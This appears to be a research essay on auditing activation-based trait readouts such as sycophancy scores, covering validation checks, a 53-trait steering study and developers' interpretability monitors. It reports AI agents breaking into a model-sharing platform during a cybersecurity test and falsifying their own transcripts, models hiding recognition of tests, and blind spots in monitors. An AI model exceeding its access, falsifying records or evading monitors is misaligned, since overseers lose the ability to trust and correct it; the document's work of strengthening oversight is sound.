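The auditor first specifies which layer and tokens the readout will use, for example "the average over the assistant's reply, 60% of the way up the model". This prevents anyone from picking the layer that happens to score best or switching to a more convenient token rule later. If the auditor has to search for a layer, the final score must come from texts not used in the search. A reasonable pass mark is that the conclusion also holds at layers up to 10% of the model's depth on either side. Checking this takes almost no extra compute, because one pass through the model computes every layer. But a layer chosen in advance can still be a bad choice, for example if a lie detector at that layer mostly measures obedience.

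Another team should be able to recompute the score from the published account, so it must include the exact prompts, the chat template, the model version, the code and a list of the tokens excluded from the average. Noël specified the exact version of every model, used code to check that task texts were identical byte for byte, and used a script to fill in every number in the paper from saved results. Noël also wrote down two predictions before looking at the relevant data, and one of them failed.

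In one check, a second team repeats the measurement, and the audit passes if the two teams' scores differ by less than a tenth of the effect the audit reports. This takes a few days, and for a closed model the developer has to give outsiders access. The check can't reveal a mistake in code that both teams use.

### Several prompts and a scrambled baseline

The auditor asks several people to write contrast prompts independently and reports the score from each set to show how much the score depends on wording. Ranking models probably takes about ten sets. Noël estimated nine pairs of framings, and using the differences measured in the OLMo-2 family raises that to ten. Both estimates treat every pair as a separate choice, although pairs can share a framing. Accounting for this overlap raised the requirement to 56 evaluation framings, so ten sets may be too few.

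A claim that training made one model more sycophantic needs less precision. An audit could reasonably require at least nine of ten sets to agree on the direction of the change. If each set were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, nine or more would agree about 2% of the time (22 in 1,024).

Most of the work is writing the prompts and generating answers to build each direction. Scoring takes little extra compute, because the auditor can project the same saved activations onto all ten directions. The check can't detect a misconception that all the prompt writers share, such as the idea that flattery is always warm.

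Using ten pairs of instructions also makes it easier to build a good content-free direction. With five pairs, there are only 32 ways to assign random signs, so even a perfect direction can rank no higher than first out of 32. Many of the resulting scrambled directions keep much of the trait. If every pair contributes equally, reversing one of five leaves (4 − 1)/5, or 60%, of the trait's contribution. With ten pairs, the auditor can reverse exactly five, in any of 252 ways, so the trait cancels and only the differences between pairs remain.

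The real direction should score at least two standard deviations above the average scrambled one. The test takes minutes because it needs no new answers. However, scrambling also cancels any confound that all the pairs share. If every sycophantic instruction produces longer answers, a direction that tracks length will score well above its scrambled versions.

### Testing the readout on different texts

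An auditor can catch some of these shared confounds by building a text-only baseline from length, layout and topic, then testing the readout on texts that the baseline cannot separate. With 100 sycophantic and 100 candid texts, the AUROC of a random classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a baseline score of 0.55 is compatible with chance. The readout passes if its AUROC on these texts is within 0.05 of its original value. This check takes an afternoon, but it covers only the features that someone thought to count.

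Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a similar comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using single neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, which suggests that they respond to more than vocabulary. But they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is why an auditor should also try simpler methods.

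Crossed test sets take more work to build, since two levels each of trait, topic, format and length give 16 combinations, or 400 texts at 25 per combination. Suppose that sycophancy raises the average score by 2.0, while changing the topic raises it by 0.9, the length by 0.5 and the format by 0.4. If these effects simply add up and the lowest-scoring candid group averages 0, the lowest-scoring sycophantic group will average 2.0 and the highest-scoring candid group 1.8. A strict but clear pass mark is for every sycophantic group to average higher than every candid one. The readout passes narrowly here, but it would fail if the length effect were 0.8.

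Confirming the labels takes 40 hours in total if three people each spend two minutes on each of the 400 texts. An AI agent can do much of the writing. Von Klinski and colleagues began with a few human-written questions for each persona and had an agent write more, test them and revise the ones that failed. The agent stopped at 100 accepted question-and-answer pairs or after ten rounds without improvement. A crossed set still does not control for any fifth property that varies with the trait.

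### Other traits, raters and roles

To check that a score measures sycophancy and not a similar trait, the auditor measures sycophancy and at least one such trait, such as agreeableness, using the activation readout and either human ratings or a record of behaviour. The auditor then enters the correlations in a trait-by-method matrix. The two measures of sycophancy should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with any measure of agreeableness. This is hard to establish with small samples, since an observed correlation of 0.50 across 200 answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60. The matrix also can't separate traits that all the methods confuse.

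The human raters should not know the readout's scores, and their sample should include answers that the AI judge discarded. Rating 200 answers takes three people about 20 hours in total. The auditor should also rebuild the direction using another company's AI judge to filter the answers. The readout passes if it still predicts the human ratings after adjusting for answer length, and if the conclusion stays the same with the new judge. Neither test catches a mistake that the human raters and AI judges share.

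The last check extends the shared-persona test for sycophancy to long conversations. The auditor places a sycophantic reply and a matched candid one after several persona prompts, then after 15 turns about code and 15 turns about a user's grief. The gap between the two replies' scores should never reverse and should keep at least half its original size. Changing the reply should also move the score more than changing the persona. The auditor can reuse existing replies, so the check mostly takes computing time. It doesn't cover untested personas, and the model might never have written the inserted replies in the settings tested.

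### Which checks a claim needs

Comparing one model before and after training is easier than the other common uses, because both versions can process the same text. The invented chatbot from earlier scored 0.0 for sycophancy on coding and 3.0 on personal advice, although it was equally sycophantic in both. If training raises the trait by 0.5, the scores become 0.5 and 3.5. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones gives 0.5 for both topics, which removes the difference between them.

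This works only if training has not changed how the model responds to the text's other properties. A model trained on counselling transcripts might respond more strongly to emotional language, raising its score by 0.9 on advice but 0.5 on coding. The auditor should therefore report the change for each kind of text, and ideally also check how far the scores on scrambled directions moved, because training can shift activations in many directions at once.

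Using identical text does not rule out a related trait as the cause of a change. If training made the model warmer, a sycophancy readout that also responds to warmth would rise on every text. The auditor therefore still needs the matrix to say that sycophancy increased, and not just that something changed.

An auditor comparing two versions of a model also has to decide which text to hold fixed. If both versions read the same finished replies, the scores show how each version represents text it didn't write. If the auditor instead reads the activations just before the reply, the user's message is still identical, but the scores reflect the answer each version is about to write. Trait directions can change during training, so the result should hold with a direction taken from either version.

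Ranking different models is harder because each has its own activations, and models can respond differently to the same prompts. Noël measured how well 36 pairs of framings agreed on the order of four Qwen2.5 models, using a statistic that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.066, against a typical 0.740 in simulated studies of the same shape where the models really differed. Averaging over the framings also shrank the gap between the highest and lowest model from 0.102 in the published scores to 0.023. These results concern test recognition, but anyone ranking models by a character trait should report the same statistic.

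An absolute claim, such as that a model is "highly sycophantic", demands still more, because a shift that affects every model equally still makes each score wrong. The generalizability coefficient ignores such shifts, but its stricter relative, the dependability coefficient, includes them:

Φ = Vm / (Vm + (Vf + Vmf)/k + (Vi + Vmi)/n + Vr/(kn))

Here Vf is the variance between pairs of framings, Vi is the variance between blocks of items, and the other terms mean the same as before. For one pair and one sample of items, Noël found a Φ of 0.014, compared with 0.018 for ranking. Even with a high Φ, the auditor would still need human ratings of answers across the whole range of scores to establish what counts as "highly" sycophantic.

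The table matches the checks to four kinds of claim.

| Check | Before and after training, same text | Ranking models | Absolute level | Choosing conversations to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and token rule chosen in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full account of the implementation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content-free direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blind human labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
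| Text-only baseline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten sets of contrast prompts | Yes | Yes, or more | Yes, or more | Optional |
| Crossed test sets | Optional | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Trait-by-method matrix | Yes, if the claim names a trait | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Second judge | Optional | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Role-play and long conversations | Optional | If the claim covers them | Yes | Yes |

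The minimum set is the four checks that every claim needs, plus the text-only baseline whenever the texts differ. One person could probably complete it for a single trait in a week or two, not counting the human ratings. The fuller set is for results that rank models publicly, influence a decision to release a model, or describe a model's character without qualification.

### The case against a heavy standard

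A demanding standard could make audits rare. Zeng and colleagues report that a full series of steering tests took between 3.0 and 12.6 hours per trait on one graphics processor, depending on the model and hardware. At ten hours each, testing 53 traits in two models would take 1,060 hours, and repeating everything with ten sets of prompts would take 10,600. Readouts alone take much less time. Noël's main experiments on ten small models took about six hours on a consumer graphics card, although the models processed fixed prompts and did not have to write answers. In most audits, human ratings are likely to cost more than computing.

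Delay also matters, because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, and by November 11 Mowshowitz was reviewing the card for their successors. An audit that took three months would describe a model that its developer had already replaced. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, an alternative to reading its activations, is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

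Sometimes the alternative to an imperfect readout is no readout. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an independent evaluator, mentions activations or interpretability. METR's investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Even a readout with known confounds would have given investigators evidence that did not come from the agents' own writing.

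A lighter standard is easiest to justify when a readout is used only to choose which conversations people inspect. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are seriously sycophantic, and the 1,000 with the highest scores include 60 of them. Reviewers would find about one in a random sample of 1,000, so the readout helps them find about 60 times as many, even if its scores partly track length. This fits *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes working directly on practical problems and judging progress by empirical feedback.

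But the cases a monitor finds are little evidence about the ones it misses. In this example, 40 cases remain among the 99,000 unflagged conversations, so a random check of 1,000 would find only 0.4 on average. If the readout favours long answers, it might miss nearly all short flattery without anyone noticing. An audit should therefore include a few dozen planted examples of short, cool or technical flattery, even for a monitor that needs only light testing. If developers start to treat a low score as evidence that a conversation is safe, that stronger claim requires the fuller set of checks.

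### The audit of 53 traits

The broadest application of persona vectors so far shows how the protocol works in a real study. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of these, 17 were traits of clinicians, 8 of primary-school teachers and 9 of AI agents, and the other 19 were general. For each trait, they built a direction from contrasting responses, then added it to the model's activations at five to seven layers and at several strengths. They used gpt-oss-20b to rate how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

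A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A trait that started below 70 was steerable if it rose by at least 10 points and intractable if it barely rose. Traits also counted as intractable if the method gave no usable direction. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one. gpt-oss-20b had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable traits, excluding "evil", for which the standard method failed.

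All nine agent traits were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. Six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be among those seven about once in 1,800 tries.

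Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable. For "evil", they took a direction from a version of gpt-oss-20b that other developers had trained to be less restrained, and added it to the original model. The average evil score was 61.61, with a standard deviation of 44.42, which suggests that many answers were either very evil or not evil at all.

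| Check | What Zeng and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Layer and token rule | Average over the response; steering gains averaged over five to seven layers |
| Several sets of contrast prompts | No comparison between sets |
| Content-free direction | None |
| Text-only baseline | None |
| Crossed test sets | None |
| Trait-by-method matrix | Pairs of traits steered together, without a second method |
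| Human labels and second judge | One psychologist rated the traits, not the answers; a second judge scored three traits |
| Role-play and long conversations | Single-turn answers only |
| Implementation | Detailed settings and costs; no overall random seed; individual scores kept for 22 traits |

The text-only baseline and crossed sets matter less here than for most readouts, because the labels come from judged answers, not projections. Averaging over layers also avoids the inflated result that comes from reporting only the best layer. When Zeng and colleagues varied their cut-offs, moving the cut-off for unsteered scores between 65 and 75 changed no labels, but moving the cut-off for gains between 5 and 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model.

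The missing content-free direction, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, is a more serious problem. Strong steering in any direction may disturb a model enough to make it invent facts or exaggerate, and those are among the traits that rose most. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4 points on average, so either the direction was wrong or steering at that strength damaged the answers. Testing random directions of the same length would help to show which. Testing one at full strength and five layers would take about a sixth of the original test's computation, since it needs 5 settings and the original used 30.

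The natural label depends much less on directions and mostly reflects how the judge scored ordinary answers. A trait that starts above 90 cannot gain more than 10 points anyway. Zeng and colleagues found that the unsteered score, together with any refusal to produce examples, predicted the full label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. This can save money, but it also means the activations added little to many of the labels. The finding about clinician traits, for example, is mainly evidence about the models' visible behaviour, and it would be more convincing if people had rated some of the answers.

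The study is therefore reasonable as an exploration of how two models respond to steering. It doesn't show that the 53 directions can measure those traits in ordinary conversations, since it never tests them as readouts. Its comparison of the two models is also tentative, because they differ in size, developer and training, and one of them was the judge.

### How developers use internal readouts

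In its recent system cards, Anthropic uses several tools to read activations, mostly to investigate misconduct and whether models recognize that they are being tested, rather than to score lasting traits. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way up Claude Mythos Preview. It then found the features that mattered for a particular action by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output.

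*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. This is a form of convergent validation, but it supports particular findings more than it shows how often the tool is wrong.

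For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how far an internal state, such as recognising a test, influenced what the model did. For test recognition, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the card's wording leaves the true frequency unclear and that the card gives little or no estimate of how test recognition changes the model's behaviour.

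Comparing the four percentages ranks the models, and a large number of transcripts isn't enough to support a ranking, because the tools might work better on Mythos 5.2 than on Opus 5. Two of the checks adapt easily to this kind of score. For a content-free baseline, Anthropic could give the investigator internal readings from a different transcript and count how many cases still score 6 or higher. For a text-only baseline, it could give the investigator only the transcript, without the interpretability tools. If either version produced a figure near 43%, the internal readings would have contributed little.

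Anthropic does not yet seem to base its decisions mainly on internal evidence. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the internal evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card for those earlier models was, but did not test the models.

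On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was already running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. Both statements concern monitoring in general, and a trait readout that has not passed even the minimum checks deserves no more confidence than these tools. It is reasonable to use such a readout to flag conversations for human review, but a low score should not exempt a conversation from review.
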